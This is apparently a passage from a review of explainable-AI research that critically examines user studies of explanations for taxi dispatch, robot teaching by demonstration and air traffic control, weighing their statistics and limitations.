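A cell with six expected requests and three available taxis, in a city that averages two requests per cell, has an index of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. But the researchers set the index to 0 wherever there are no available taxis, so a cell with six expected requests and no competing taxis gets the same colour as one with no expected requests. A driver using the map could therefore avoid a promising cell even if the policy had evaluated it correctly.

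Twenty-eight people played two 12-step rounds of a taxi game, one with ADESSE and one with five saliency maps made by the general-purpose method LIME. They rated ADESSE higher on all seven satisfaction scales and took 27% less time to choose each move with ADESSE (p = 0.007). Their average reward was 98.2 with ADESSE and 90.2 with LIME. This difference was not significant (p = 0.08) and is smaller than the 10 points a driver earns for one passenger, but the paper's abstract presents it as a result.

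The experiment therefore shows better satisfaction and speed, but not clearly better decisions. Nobody played without an explanation, so people might have done just as well with the advice alone. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often players followed the advice but do not report the results, so it is unclear whether ADESSE changed how much they relied on the agent.

Twelve steps are also too few for people to learn much about an adviser from results. Even if a player could tell after each step whether the advice was right, an adviser that is right half the time would have about a 19% chance of being right on at least eight of the 12 steps. One that is right 70% of the time would have about a 28% chance of being right on fewer than eight. Players could easily misjudge either adviser. Judging them would be harder still in a real taxi game, because a good move can end without a passenger.

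Advice can also be a general rule that people apply themselves. Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used an algorithm to extract short tips from records of earlier decisions and gave the tips to people managing a virtual kitchen. The tips improved performance more than simpler alternatives did, and people combined them with their own experience to find further improvements. The tips covered what to do, but not why an agent had made a particular recommendation.

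### Naming the feature a person should correct

An explanation can also help a person teach an agent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) worked with a robot arm that people guide by hand to teach it to carry a mug across a table. The mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Someone who concentrates on keeping it upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot then can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't thinking about it.

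The method looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations and names them when asking for more demonstrations, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". Unlike feature importance, which shows what drove a decision, this request tells people what their demonstrations left unclear.

The learning program assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

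exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the path's value on a feature, θ is how much that feature should count, and β is how carefully the person attended to it. If β is 0 for the distance to the laptop, the demonstrations carry no information about how much that distance should count. After naming the laptop, the program can assume a high β for it in the new demonstrations.

Twelve people gave demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers used these demonstrations to retrain the robot's reward function, then measured how well the paths it scored highest met the true aims.

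| What people received first | Average change in the robot's score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| A sentence naming the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The sentence did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the comparison favored it because only the demonstrations that followed the sentence got the adjusted β values. Without that adjustment, their score was −0.017, no better than the others. When all three conditions got the adjustment, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

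Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations. That is still a practical benefit, because the program has no good reason to assume that people focused on the laptop unless it has asked them to. People who were told which feature to work on did report concentrating on it, whereas those who had watched the robot often worked on the wrong one. But the researchers had chosen the feature in advance, so the sentence always named the right one. If the method picked the wrong feature, the program would also misread the new demonstrations.

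Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and they had no clear preference for it. Five preferred the sentence, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Evidence from traffic control

Air traffic controllers work under time pressure and have long professional training. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a system that proposes new routes for aircraft that would otherwise come too close to each other. The system used a genetic algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. Eleven experts and ten students saw either the proposed solution alone or a heatmap of safe and unsafe changes to each aircraft's path. The heatmap let them check what would happen if they turned an aircraft the other way, so it is more like a set of counterfactual outcomes than a ranking of features.

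With the heatmap, participants' brain activity indicated a slightly lower workload (p = 0.034), and they were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). The heatmap made no significant difference to how much they thought the system would improve their work (p = 0.62). The paper doesn't report how well they resolved the conflicts, so the lower workload isn't evidence of better control. It might even mean that they examined the problem less closely.

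In interviews, experts favoured the plain solution and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen. Participants saw more use for it in training and planning, where there is more time. Controllers may not need an explanation for every recommendation. The preliminary study *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) found that controllers wanted one less often when the advice matched their own plan.

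In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone and computed feature importance for its decisions, a method closer to those in the earlier sections. They didn't test the explanations on people, and the scores themselves are doubtful. The scores measure how the highest Q-value responds to small changes in each input, which doesn't show why the agent turned left and not right. The coordinates of the no-fly zone scored highest near the zone, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agent was concentrating on safety. But the zone they describe has a fixed position. If it never moved during training, the agent couldn't have learned how to respond to changes in those coordinates, and their scores may mean very little.

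Other work concerns supervisors who must decide when to take control. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes summaries of a driving agent's policy to help them, and its initial user study suggests only that the summaries may help. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a project that has added scenarios and performance measures to existing simulations of power grids, railways and air traffic to test AI assistance for operators.

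### Time pressure, expertise and information people can use

None of these experiments gave people the same explanation with and without time pressure, so the effect of time pressure has to be inferred by comparing studies. In Minecraft and Overcooked, people had to follow the explanation while playing under time pressure. The only clear gain in performance came from short phrases given to slower players. People could read the robot's sentence before the demonstration and then concentrate on moving the arm. These comparisons suggest explaining a fast-moving agent before or after the action where possible. Researchers could test this by giving the same explanation to one group between sessions and to another during play.

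Expertise is also hard to compare, because it can mean knowing the task or knowing the agent. The Minecraft experts were good at the game but had never played with the partner. They did worse with explanations, perhaps because the partner behaved much as they expected. Explanations might have been worth the time if its policy had made unusual choices. In air traffic control, the heatmap had about the same effect on measured workload for experts and students, even though their preferences differed. An experienced doctor may know a lot about sepsis but little about a treatment policy, so years of practice alone are a poor guide to how much explanation that doctor needs.

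Explanations seem more promising when people can act on them. A Minecraft player who knows that the partner is fetching stone can fetch wood, and a person who knows which feature confused the robot can demonstrate it more carefully. In Overcooked, by contrast, participants complained that they couldn't ask the agent to divide the work differently, and its announced subtask might change before they could plan around it. Usable information doesn't guarantee better performance, though, and an explanation that amounts to an instruction may improve results without helping anyone understand the policy better.

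A counterfactual state could suggest an action to a busy doctor without instructing the doctor to take it. For the second invented patient, whose pressure was 62, the display could show that the recommendation would switch from fluid to the drug if the pressure were below 60. The doctor would then know to measure the pressure again before giving the fluid. If a patient's pressure were far from the threshold, the display could omit the message to save the doctor reading time.
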